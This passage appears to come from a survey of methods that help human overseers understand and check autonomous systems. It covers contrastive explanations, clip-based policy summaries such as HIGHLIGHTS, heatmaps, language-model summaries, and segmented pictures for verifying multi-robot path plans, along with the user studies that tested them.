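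In *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 22 people checked plans for a team of four emergency robots. The researchers had planted errors in the descriptions of the robots and tasks that the planner used. Participants could ask why a particular robot was not doing a task, and the software planned that alternative and explained how it differed from the original plan. In one sample answer, a dump truck would take much longer than an ambulance to clear some debris, and the ambulance's speed is given as 40 metres per second. Its real speed was 8 metres per second, so the answer exposes one of the planted errors.

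Participants with these explanations fixed 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for those with an earlier contrastive method that gave less information about the robots and tasks. But 75% of their plans still had at least one error, and they were right only 18.2% of the time about whether the plan was now correct. Choosing their own foils seems to have helped people find particular faults, but it didn't show them what they had failed to ask about.

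Asking for a foil also takes time. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether software could predict one, in an experiment where 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters. The foil was either the choice the software predicted most people would make, the participant's own first answer, or a random exercise. Predicted foils and participants' own answers led to similar accuracy and learning. Random foils led to somewhat less learning, but the difference was only marginally significant. A good prediction may therefore be enough for ordinary decisions. It is likely to fail when an overseer has an unusual reason to disagree, such as a radio message that the system has no record of.

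Three of the four ship's officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One suggested that the system could offer the first alternative and let the supervisor change it. This looks like the best arrangement because an officer short of time would have something to compare, and one with more time could replace a weak alternative. The replacement need not be a route the planner has already considered. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a method by Krarup and colleagues that turns a person's question into constraints, adds them to the planning problem and solves it again.

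### Reasons the system actually used

Costs written by designers make it easier to give a faithful explanation. The collision risk shown in Jose and colleagues' display is a number that the planner added up to choose the route, and anyone with access to the costs can check the arithmetic. PolicyExplainer uses a decision tree to explain a network's actions, but the network never ran the tree's tests and may have reached the same actions in another way.

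A real reason can be misleading when it is not the only one. In the invented example, removing collision risk from the totals leaves 8 for the chosen route and 10 for the original, so the ship would still turn. It would also turn if only rule breaking were removed, with totals of 10 and 40. Either reason is enough to make the ship turn, but the officer sees only collision risk. An officer who learns by radio that the other ship will keep clear might then expect the system to return to its original route, and be surprised when it keeps turning. Recalculating the choice without the displayed reason would show that the ship would still turn.

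The displayed reason also depends on how heavily the designers weighted each cost. If they had weighted rule breaking five times as heavily, the chosen route's advantage on it would be 50 instead of 10, and the display would show the rule as the reason, even though the two routes were the same. That explanation would still describe the planner's choice accurately, but it wouldn't show that the weights were sensible.

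Developers can give a learned system some of the same advantage if they plan for it. Amitai and colleagues' driving network has a separate output for each kind of reward, and the sum of these outputs determines the action. The bars therefore show values the network actually used to choose. Each value is still a learned estimate, however, and the bars don't show what led the network to it. If a network outputs only one total per action, developers can't recover the parts from the total, because many combinations of rewards add up to the same number.

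## Showing how a system behaves through selected examples

The comparison on the officer's screen explains why the ship should turn instead of slowing down in this encounter, but not how the system would handle a fishing fleet or a narrow channel. A policy summary is meant to show how a system behaves in general, using a small set of situations or clips. Most summaries consist of clips, although *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) draws the behaviour of a whole team as a graph of tasks. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of software that prescribes medical treatment. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for one patient's prescription after the software has chosen it, while a summary shows beforehand what the software would prescribe for patients in various conditions.

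An overseer who has to decide when to intervene needs the summary more than the explanation, because there may be no time for the explanation. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies people who can temporarily take over from a system, such as drivers of self-driving cars. In its model every takeover carries a penalty, so the driver should step in only where the car would do worse than the driver by more than that penalty. The driver therefore has to predict what the car will do. A driver who already knows that the car behaves badly in the leftmost lane can take over as soon as it starts to move left.

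People could learn how a system behaves by watching it for long enough, but most of what they would see is uneventful, such as a car sitting in traffic for an hour. Researchers have tried two main ways of choosing the useful moments to show them.

### Choosing clips by importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments when a wrong action would be costly. Their algorithm measures the importance of a state s as the gap between the highest and lowest action values:

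I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

On an empty sea, every course has about the same value, so the gap is small. With a vessel dead ahead, one course may have a value of 8 and another a value of 1, so the gap is large. The algorithm works as follows, with the numbers that Amir and Amir used for a version of Pac-Man.

1. Run the system in a simulator and keep a rolling record of its last 40 states and actions.
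2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. If the list has fewer than five clips, add this state. If the list is full, add it only if it is more important than the least important state on the list, and delete that one.
4. Let the simulation run for ten more states, then save the last 40 as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the moment and what followed.
5. Wait until 50 states have passed before considering another one, so that clips don't overlap.
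6. Repeat this over 50 simulated games and show the clips that remain.

Suppose a ship's system meets the five situations below, in order. They are far enough apart for the algorithm to consider each one, and the list has room for only two clips. The action values are invented.

| Situation | Starboard | Hold course | Port | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Vessel head-on | 8 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
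| Shallows to port | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Another vessel head-on | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Kayak ahead | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The first two situations fill the list. The shallows then replace open water, and the second head-on vessel replaces the shallows. The kayak scores too low to be added. The officer ends up with two clips of nearly the same encounter.

Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing each new state only with the most similar one on the list. The second head-on encounter replaces the first, and the shallow-water state stays. The two clips then show the officer one head-on encounter and one stretch of shallow water.

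The waiting period in step 5 can cause the algorithm to skip important moments. If a near miss comes 20 states after the moment that triggered a clip, the clip has already ended and the algorithm is not yet considering new ones, so nobody sees the near miss. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) avoided this by recording 10,000 steps first and then working through them from the most important down.

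Amir and Amir tested the clips on 40 people, who watched summaries of two Pac-Man agents at a time and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips of the agent's first moves. The first moves were especially misleading when the best agent faced the worst, perhaps because the best agent seemed to take risks early on. Overseers who judge a system after watching it for a few minutes could be misled in the same way. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse clips helped further when the two agents were hardest to tell apart.

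People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what was left out.

### Faults that the system's own values hide

The kayak in the table is the most serious omission. The system gives "hold course" a value of 8 because it has not learned that a kayak is an obstacle. The ship would run the kayak down, but the clip that would have warned the officer has an importance of only 1. If the correct value were 0, the importance would be 7, the same as for the first head-on vessel. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained agents may fail to recognise states that people would find important, and suggest combining the values of several agents. This would help if at least one of them had learned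 that kayaks are obstacles.

An attentive officer might notice that the summary contains no small boats. The method in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) relies partly on people noticing such gaps. It shows them the states in which, by the system's own estimate, its choice of action matters most. If a situation then arises that matters to the person but resembles nothing in the summary, the person should take over, because the system apparently doesn't rate the situation as critical.

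Their first experiment suggests that people are not good at noticing when a set of examples leaves out an important situation. It gave 72 people one of six introductions to a Pong player. People who saw the player make a wrong move trusted it much less than people who saw a correct set of states. People whose set left out an important kind of shot trusted it about as much as those with the correct set. They were slightly more inclined to take over, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Pong has only a few kinds of situation, and a missing one would be harder to spot among the thousands that a ship can meet. It would be safer for experienced officers to list the situations that matter and for developers to show the system in each of them, whatever values the system itself assigns.

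Changing the formula for importance changes which examples people see. Huber and colleagues used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because their Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some nearly interchangeable. The agents had hardly tried some actions, so the lowest value could be meaningless. But this formula can give a dangerous situation low importance when two actions are safe. In the table, it lowers the importance of the shallows from 4 to 1, although turning to port would be just as bad as before.

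Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the original gap by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over a whole run. They tested this on runs from throughout the training of a simulated moon lander. The five runs that ranked highest by the original gap all used the full 1,000 steps allowed and earned an average reward of 117. The five that ranked highest by the new measure averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The new measure is better for finding the agent's best behaviour, but an overseer has more use for the runs that went wrong, which it would tend to rank lower.

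### Choosing clips that let a learner predict the rest

The other approach treats the viewer as a learner. A good summary is one from which the learner can work out what the system would do in situations that the summary doesn't show. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as choosing the set of examples T that maximises

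ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k.

Here π* is the system's real policy, M is a model of how the viewer learns, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would reconstruct from the examples T, ρ measures how similar the two policies are, and k is the number of examples.

Choosing the examples is difficult. Lage and colleagues compared two learners. One predicts that the system will do whatever it did in the most similar examples. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the system's goal, then predicts how the system would pursue it. In simulations, each learner usually did best with examples chosen for it and often did badly with examples chosen for the other. On test questions about a grid of coloured squares, the learner that inferred goals answered 100% correctly with examples chosen for it and 22% correctly with examples chosen for the imitator.

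People were less predictable. In an experiment, 147 participants each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. Some predicted drug choices for simulated HIV patients, with the disease and drugs disguised. Of these, 78% described looking for similar cases, and they did better with examples chosen for an imitator (45% correct) than with examples chosen for a learner who infers goals (33%). On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference (38% and 37%), but how people reasoned did. Those who described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These subgroups had only 20 and 11 people, and many of the other descriptions were too vague to classify.

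All these results were better than guessing, which would give 25% for the drugs and 20% on the grid. But even with the best-matched summary, people were wrong about the drugs more than half the time, while the simulated learners, given matched examples, got at least two-thirds of the same questions right. An overseer who relied on such predictions to decide when to step in would often be mistaken.

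Menkes and colleagues raise a different objection, that some behaviour isn't worth predicting. Suppose a car sometimes changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Empty roads are common, so a summary built for overall accuracy would include clips of them, but the driver doesn't need to take over there. Selection by importance would leave these clips out.

Reconstruction has a clear advantage over importance for finding faults, because an imitator learns from what the system did and doesn't need the system's values. If the ship often ran down kayaks, leaving every kayak out of the examples would make the imitator's predictions worse, even though the ship's own values show nothing wrong. A rare fault would still be likely to be left out, because it hardly affects the average prediction error.

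### Overseers who can take over a car

Menkes and colleagues tested an imitation-based summary on the decision an overseer actually faces. They built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but switched in the leftmost lane to a crude policy that either only accelerated or only slowed down.

To score a possible summary S, they trained a small model f to predict the car's actions from the clips in S alone. They then tested the model on a separate set D of recorded states and actions:

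Score(S) = (1/|D|) Σ log P_f(a | s),

where P_f(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to the action the car really took. If the model gives that action a probability of 0.9, the state contributes −0.1 to the sum. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the state contributes −2.3. The best summaries therefore score closest to zero. There are too many possible sets of clips to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combined parts of the sets that had scored well. Each summary had five episodes, because people in a pilot study found seven too long.

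In the main study, 160 people watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. They then answered ten questions, each with two driving scenes that paused partway through, and chose the scene in which they would take over. In five questions, one of the scenes stopped just before the car drove badly. The other five had no right answer and did not count. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to pick out the leftmost lane.

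This is good evidence that the choice of clips affects when people intervene, although the p-value doesn't measure how large the benefit was. The clips were compared with a deliberately poor summary, so the result doesn't show whether they would beat HIGHLIGHTS or an hour of ordinary watching. People also had to choose one scene from each pair, so they never had to decide whether to intervene at all. A driver who had become suspicious of everything the car did could have scored well on this test while taking over far too often on a real road. The fault also covered a whole lane, which makes it much easier to represent in five episodes than a fault involving one kind of vehicle.

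In the pilot study, people watched a summary of one car's driving and tried to pick out the same car among others that drove quite differently. If the summary included a collision, they tended to choose a car that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. One crash in five clips can give the impression that a car crashes often. Selecting clips by importance is likely to make this worse, since it favours dangerous moments. Amir and Amir had already recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is. A simple way to do this would be to caption a clip "one of two crashes in 1,000 hours".

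Huang and colleagues' second experiment compared showing people selected moments with letting them watch ordinary driving. They trained two simulated cars, one for less than a third as long as the other. The two crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving for each car, and then rated how likely they would be to take control in various scenes. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the less trained car than from the other (p = 0.001). They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either car in the scenes that mattered, which is helpful if the car can handle the scene but dangerous if it can't.

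Overseers must learn how a system behaves again whenever developers update it. Separate summaries are a poor way to compare the old and new versions, because both may show the same critical moments handled equally well. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, instead showed the two versions side by side in the situation where their scores differed most. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game, and the software then offered them an updated agent that could be better or worse. The side-by-side clips made participants significantly better at judging whether the agent had improved, especially when the update had made it worse. Without the clips, they tended to assume that their corrections had helped. The method needs a reliable score to choose the situation, so it could miss damage that the score doesn't measure.

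### Adding heatmaps to the clips

Clips show what a system does but not which parts of the scene influenced it, so Huber and colleagues tested whether adding heatmaps helps. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either random clips or clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without a green heatmap on top.

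Participants then did two tasks. In one, they picked the agent that played better from each of the three possible pairs. In the other, they named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for relevant objects and losing points for irrelevant ones.

| What people saw | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with heatmaps | 65% | 0.73 |
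| Selected clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| Selected clips with heatmaps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without heatmaps, people did significantly better with selected clips than with random ones on both tasks (p = 0.014 for choosing the better player and p = 0.008 for naming objects). With heatmaps, they did so only for naming objects. Adding heatmaps made no significant difference in any comparison. The effect was closest to significant for choosing the better player from random clips (p = 0.062) and for written descriptions of the agents' strategies, which scored 2.13 with selected clips and heatmaps and 1.50 with selected clips alone (p = 0.088). The higher scores came mostly from people noticing that the agents relied on the area right around Pac-Man.

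A designer with limited time should therefore work on choosing the clips before adding heatmaps to them. The experiment is less conclusive about heatmaps in general. The colours moved with the video and were hard to follow, and most people never mentioned them when justifying their answers. In earlier pilots, some people thought an agent with colour spread across the screen must be good because it was considering more information, though it had not yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues also found that their maps hardly differed between actions, so even a careful viewer couldn't have used them to see why the agent went left rather than right.

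### Video or written summaries

A viewer who watches five clips still has to work out the pattern in the agent's behaviour. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to do this. Its software recorded 50 episodes of an agent in a simple grid world and used fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence. The language model then summarised the agent's behaviour from these sentences. One summary described a pattern that a viewer might need many clips to notice. An agent with a narrow field of view went forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, keeping to the right-hand wall.

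A study of 192 people compared these texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Participants rated the texts higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. They then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, the only task with right answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. For the agent with the narrow view, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. Preference and confidence alone would therefore have suggested that the text was the better aid.

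Matching the video group's accuracy is still a good result for the text, because participants had to recognise a video, which should have favoured those who had just watched one. But the three agents were very different, and one moved at random. Participants also didn't have to find a fault or decide whether to step in.

Unlike clips, written summaries can also contain false statements. Six graduate students who had trained such agents themselves checked a language model's summaries against about two minutes of video of each agent. They confirmed 82% of the points, with partial agreement counted as half. The model's summaries also covered 81% of the points in summaries the students had written themselves. None of the students who reviewed it accepted the claim in one summary that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Some of the other unconfirmed points may have been true but not visible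 in two minutes of video.

Participants liked the texts partly because they seemed to explain why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, not access to its network, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour, like a viewer's own. The guesses may be good, but a reader can easily mistake them for a report of how the agent works. With clips, viewers interpret the behaviour themselves and can at least see the evidence.

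Admoni and colleagues propose attaching clips to each pattern that the text describes. An overseer could then read that a car keeps its distance from lorries and watch it do so. If the software picks only clips that illustrate this description, the clips will always support it, so the software should also look for times when the car got too close.

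## Pictures that let a supervisor check a plan for collisions

For some questions, a picture can show an overseer everything needed to check the answer. Suppose software has planned routes for several robots that share a warehouse floor, and a supervisor has to approve the plan before the robots move. If the supervisor can see from a picture that no two robots will collide, it doesn't matter how the planner works or how often it has been wrong before. By contrast, a driver who has watched five well-chosen clips of a car still has to guess how it will behave in a situation they didn't show.

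In *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) designed pictures that let a supervisor check a plan for collisions. Multi-agent path finding means planning routes that take several robots, aircraft or other agents to their goals without collisions. The pictures are intended for settings such as air traffic control and warehouses with hazardous materials, where software suggests a plan and a person decides whether to act on it.

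### Cutting a plan into pictures

A single drawing of all the planned paths doesn't help a supervisor check for collisions. The lines often cross even in a safe plan, because robots pass the same point at different times, and the drawing doesn't show the times. A video shows them, but the supervisor has to watch every pair of robots at every moment, and eight robots make 28 pairs. Almagor and Lahijanian think people can do this only if the video runs very slowly.

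One method divides the plan into periods in which no two paths share a point, and draws one picture for each period. The supervisor only has to check that no two lines touch in any picture.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | a | b | c | d |
| Robot 2 | e | f | b | g |

Both robots visit b, robot 1 at step 2 and robot 2 at step 3, so their lines would meet there in a single drawing. Cutting the plan after step 2 gives one picture with the lines a–b and e–f and another with c–d and b–g, and the lines don't touch in either picture.

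In general, a plan of T steps has a list of cuts

1 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tᵣ = T + 1,

where picture i covers the steps from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ − 1 and r is the number of pictures. In the example the cuts are 1, 3 and 5, so r is 2.

Neither picture shows the move from step 2 to step 3. Robots can collide by being in the same place at the same step or by swapping places in a single move. If two robots swapped places at a cut, neither picture would show the collision. Almagor and Lahijanian assume that this doesn't happen, since they cut up only plans that are already free of collisions. A supervisor who doesn't want to rely on that assumption also needs to compare where the robots stop in one picture with where they start in the next.

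Letting the pictures overlap by one step would close the gap, but the example would then have no valid pictures, because robot 2 enters b in the same move in which robot 1 leaves it. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) extended the scheme to robots that move continuously. Each picture begins when the previous one ends, and a cut can fall partway through a move, so the pictures show all of the motion.

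### Soundness, completeness and simplicity

Almagor and Lahijanian judge a way of explaining by whether it is sound (an explanation exists only when the claim is true), complete (every true claim has an explanation) and simple (explanations are easy to find and check). The segment pictures are sound for the claim that no two robots will be in the same place at the same step, because if two were, their lines would touch even in a picture of that step alone. By contrast, a heatmap isn't sound as evidence that a ship's network has recognised a vessel.

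Allowing more pictures means more safe plans can be explained, but the explanations can take longer to check. If the supervisor accepts one picture per step, every collision-free plan has an explanation, but 40 pictures for a 40-step plan are not much better than a slow video. A limit of three pictures makes checking quick but leaves many safe plans without an explanation.

### Finding the fewest pictures

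For an existing plan, a greedy algorithm can find the smallest number of pictures needed by making each one cover as much of the plan as it can.

1. Start a picture at the first step, and keep a list of the places each robot has visited in it.
2. Look at the next step. If no robot enters a place on another robot's list, add the step to the picture.
3. If one does, end the picture before that step and start a new one there, with empty lists.
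4. Continue to the end of the plan.

In the example, steps 1 and 2 fit in one segment. At step 3, robot 2 enters b, which is already on robot 1's list, so the algorithm cuts the plan there.

The algorithm divides the plan into as few pictures as possible, and it needs only one pass through the plan. It makes the first picture as long as it can without lines touching, so the first picture in any other division ends at the same step or earlier. The algorithm's second picture therefore starts at the same step as the other division's or later. If no lines touch during a stretch of time, none touch after its beginning is removed, so the algorithm's second picture can run at least as far as the other division's. The same reasoning applies to every later picture, so no other division can cover the plan with fewer pictures.

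### Fast plans and easily checked plans

A different plan for the same robots may need fewer pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian show this with robots that must all pass through a corridor one cell wide. In the fastest plan, the robots follow directly behind one another, so each keeps entering the cell that the one ahead has just left, and nearly every step needs its own picture. If each robot waits until the one ahead has gone through, the plan needs only one picture per robot but takes far longer.

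Applying their definitions to five robots and a corridor of 20 cells gives these figures.

| Interval between robots | Steps in the plan | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 26 | 24 |
| 5 steps | 42 | 8 |
| 20 steps | 102 | 5 |

Five pictures is the minimum, because all five robots use the same cells and no two can do so in the same picture. The middle row looks like the best tradeoff, because it cuts the number of pictures by two-thirds and adds 16 steps, while removing three more pictures adds another 60.

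Planners often divide the floor into cells, and a coarse grid can reduce a corridor with room for two robots to a single lane. On a finer grid, the two robots can go through side by side. That plan is fast, and a supervisor can check it with only one picture.

Finding a plan that needs few pictures is much harder than dividing a finished plan into pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a quick general method for finding answers would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem is already hard when the plan must fit in a single picture, which requires routes that share no point, even at different times. Mathematicians had already shown that finding such routes is hard for just two robots if the map has one-way passages.

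Counting pictures makes planning harder because the planner has more to track. Two robots on a grid of 100 cells have at most 10,000 combinations of positions. To count pictures, the planner must also track which robot, if either, has visited each cell during the current picture. That multiplies the number of combinations by 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

On small problems, the plan with the fewest pictures was usually only modestly longer than the fastest plan. Almagor and Lahijanian report 24 cases on standard 32-by-32 grids with two to eight robots. In 20 of them, the difference was at most ten steps, but on one map divided into rooms, the plan for three robots grew from 46 steps to 76. The saving was exactly one picture every time, for instance from four to three, which is hardly worth a long delay. The results leave out every case in which the program ran out of time or memory.

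### Planners that search for explainable plans

Later planners take a limit on the number of pictures as an input. MAPS-X grows a tree of possible movements for all the robots together, within the limits on how each robot can accelerate and turn. It counts the pictures each branch needs so far and rejects any branch that exceeds the picture limit. A "lazy" version counts them only once it has a complete plan. If the plan needs too many, it deletes part of the tree and continues searching.

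In an open space with two cars and a limit of one picture, MAPS-X found a plan within 30 seconds in 90.5% of 200 runs, compared with 7.2% for the lazy version. With no picture limit, both always succeeded. Finding a plan also took longer under tighter limits. For three robots in a hallway, the average run took about 4 seconds with no limit and 29 seconds with a limit of one picture.

In *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) adapted a standard planner to handle more robots, calling the new version XG-CBS. The standard planner first plans each route as if the other robots weren't there. When two routes collide, it makes two copies of the plan, bars a different one of the two robots from that spot at that time in each copy, and replans the barred robot's route. XG-CBS also does this for any crossing that would take the plan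 over its limit of pictures, and it explores the plans with the fewest pictures first.

One version of XG-CBS replans a route by treating every place that other robots use during a picture as blocked for that whole picture. It can miss plans that exist, but it is fast. With 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6 in roughly the time the standard planner took, though the routes became longer. A more thorough version, which tracks each route's history within the current picture, nearly always exceeded the five-minute limit on grids of this size.

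The number of pictures is only a rough measure of how easy a plan is to check, because it ignores how crowded each picture is and how close the lines come to each other. Six pictures may be little easier to check than 24 if each of the six contains 30 lines. *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian) gives an example with nine warehouse robots in which XG-CBS cut seven pictures to two. The second picture covers steps 6 to 38, which is most of the journey. A planner rewarded only for using few pictures will tend to produce crowded pictures that cover many steps, like this one.

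### Why a robot waited

A supervisor may accept that a plan is safe and still wonder why one robot stands idle for ten steps. *OMEGA* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pictures don't explain this. Its tool, also called OMEGA, converts a planner's log into a database of linked facts, using a fixed vocabulary for things like agents, collisions and replanning. The log includes the routes, the conflicts between them and the changes made to resolve them. The user picks a question, such as why a robot waited or how replanning changed the cost, and gets a short written answer beside an animated grid. The answer to the first question might be that the robot waited because of a nearby conflict.

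OMEGA works with any planner that records its log in the required format. But its answers are no more reliable than the log, so the supervisor must again trust the planner's own record. OMEGA would complement MAPS-X, particularly because planning for few pictures creates new behaviour that is hard to understand. In one MAPS-X example, a robot waits until another is far ahead in a corridor, only so that the plan can be shown with one fewer picture. A supervisor who didn't know this could easily mistake the wait for a fault.

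In a user study, people preferred OMEGA's explanations to raw planner logs in 94% of cases and rated their clarity 4.44 out of 5 on average. Raw logs are a weak baseline, and the study did not compare OMEGA with segment pictures or measure whether anyone made better decisions.

### Whether people can check the pictures

The case for segment pictures depends on people noticing crossing lines quickly and with little effort. Almagor and Lahijanian support this idea with research on the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to process what the eyes take in. One of the studies they cite is a 1959 experiment on single nerve cells in cats, which is very indirect evidence about whether a tired supervisor can find one crossing among 30 coloured lines.

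None of the work on these planners tests the pictures on people. The experiments measure the number of pictures, the number of steps and the computing time. *Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability* (Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian, 2024) also evaluates its planners on benchmark problems. The XG-CBS paper cites a survey, *How experts explain motion planner output* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021), to support the usefulness of such explanations, but the survey asked 29 experts about planning for a single robot. The experts suggested visualisations as useful explanations but didn't try out segment pictures.

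*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) is more directly relevant, as it reports four interviews and ten questionnaires about planning for many robots. It lists 23 kinds of question that people might ask about a plan or planner. Segment pictures answer only one of these, "why is this plan feasible?" Many of the others concern waiting, congestion and unexpected routes.

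Researchers could easily set up a proper test by planting collisions in some plans, showing people either a video or segment pictures, and recording how many collisions they catch, how many safe plans they reject and how long they take. The test should include crowded pictures and lines that nearly touch, because people are most likely to make mistakes on those.

A computer can check a finished plan for collisions faster and more reliably than any person, so even good results would leave open why a supervisor should do it. The greedy algorithm already does most of that check when it draws the pictures. With a short, separate checking program, the supervisor would not have to trust the planner either. The pictures are most useful to someone who has to answer for the decision, as in the heavily regulated work that the XG-CBS paper describes, and who wants to see the reasons for it.

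### What the pictures leave unchecked

A supervisor who finds no touching lines has checked the plan as drawn, but the robots may not follow it. In the two-robot example, robot 1 leaves b just as robot 2 arrives, so they collide if robot 1 stalls for one step. In longer pictures, a supervisor can't see how narrow such a gap is, because the lines don't show when each robot reaches a given point. Printing the smallest time gap between two robots at any shared point would show the supervisor how much delay the plan can tolerate without a collision.

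Delays within a picture, by contrast, are harmless, because the paths have no point in common and the robots can travel them at any speed without meeting. In the MAPS-X version, where each picture starts from the positions in which the last one ended, a fleet could use this by having every robot wait at the end of a picture until the others catch up. Warehouse robots would take longer to finish this way, and the method wouldn't work for aircraft, which can't stop and wait.

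When a fleet replans often, a plan may be out of date while the supervisor is still looking at the second picture. Brandao and colleagues' interviewees described warehouses with thousands of robots and constant replanning, where one small deviation can set off a chain of delays. *Concurrent Planning and Execution in Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, studies systems in which robots keep receiving new goals and the software replans while they move.

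The drawing also depends on the planner's map and simplifications. A fallen box that no sensor has reported will not appear in any picture. Almagor and Lahijanian treat a robot as gone once it reaches its goal, but a real robot usually stays there, where another might hit it. In the basic MAPS-X definition, paths are lines without width, so two wide robots could scrape each other even though their lines never touch. Kottinger and colleagues note that the definition extends easily to robots with a shape. Drawing each path as wide as its robot would let the supervisor see these collisions.

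Drones move in three dimensions, so two paths may cross on a flat picture even though one drone flies well above the other. This can make a safe plan look dangerous. Almagor and Lahijanian suggest dividing the air into layers, as air traffic control already does, or drawing each picture from a viewpoint where no paths cross. One such viewpoint would be enough to rule out a collision, because paths that meet in the air appear to meet from every angle. Almagor and Lahijanian leave finding such a viewpoint to later work.

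The pictures also can't show whether the robots are going to the right places. If someone has specified the wrong loading bay for a hazardous container, the planner can still produce two pictures of the delivery there, and the supervisor will find nothing wrong with them.

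## Goals and software actions that have no natural place on a map

A map has a place for a robot's destination but not for its reason for taking one street instead of another. Most of the things a software agent does, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message, also have no place on a map. A designer has to invent a layout to draw any of these.

### Two robots on the same route

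Suppose two delivery robots leave the same depot for the same address. Market Street is the shortest route, but both take Canal Street. One is avoiding the pedestrians on Market Street. The other rarely encountered Market Street in training and never learned that it was a good route.

A drawing of a route depends only on where the robot is and when. Two robots that are in the same places at the same times will therefore produce the same drawing, however it is coloured or animated. A supervisor has to change the situation to tell the robots apart.

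| Situation | Robot avoiding pedestrians | Robot avoiding an unfamiliar street |
|---|---|---|
| Market Street busy, Canal Street empty | Canal Street | Canal Street |
| Both streets empty | Market Street | Canal Street |
| Market Street empty, Canal Street busy | Market Street | Canal Street |

Emptying Market Street is enough to tell the robots apart. Filling Canal Street as well matters more for safety, because it shows that one of them would drive into a crowd. A supervisor who had watched a month of ordinary deliveries would have had no reason to expect this.

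The test can still mislead, because a robot that has learned that Market Street is always crowded may stay away without checking, just like the robot that doesn't know the street. More training on Market Street, with the pedestrians still there, would help to separate these cases. If a robot then starts using the street, unfamiliarity was probably why it had stayed away.

### Layouts that a designer imposes

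On a nautical chart, a centimetre stands for a certain distance at sea. In an imposed layout, nearness means only what the drawing method makes it mean, so people's habits from reading real maps may not apply. *Ptolemy* (2026), which draws pieces of data analysis as points on a map, lists what readers may infer. Points close together are similar and points far apart are unrelated, but a point twice as far away isn't twice as unrelated. A point's position on the page means nothing, because the axes are arbitrary.

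An imposed layout can show things that a real map hides. In *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), an agent walks through a maze to a ball and comes back. The routes overlap on a plan of the maze, so the plan doesn't show whether an agent in the third column is going out or returning. The researchers therefore added a number b, which is 0 before the agent reaches the ball and 1 afterwards, and moved the return journey to a mirror image of the maze:

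(x, y) → (2L − x, y) when b = 1,

where L is the width of the maze. If the maze is ten columns wide, an agent in column 3 appears at 3 on the way out and at 17 on the way back. The picture no longer shows where the agent is in the maze, but it does show which half of the job the agent is doing. This worked because the researchers already knew which fact was missing from the plan. With a trained neural network, nobody knows in advance which facts it keeps track of.

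### Maps of a network's internal states

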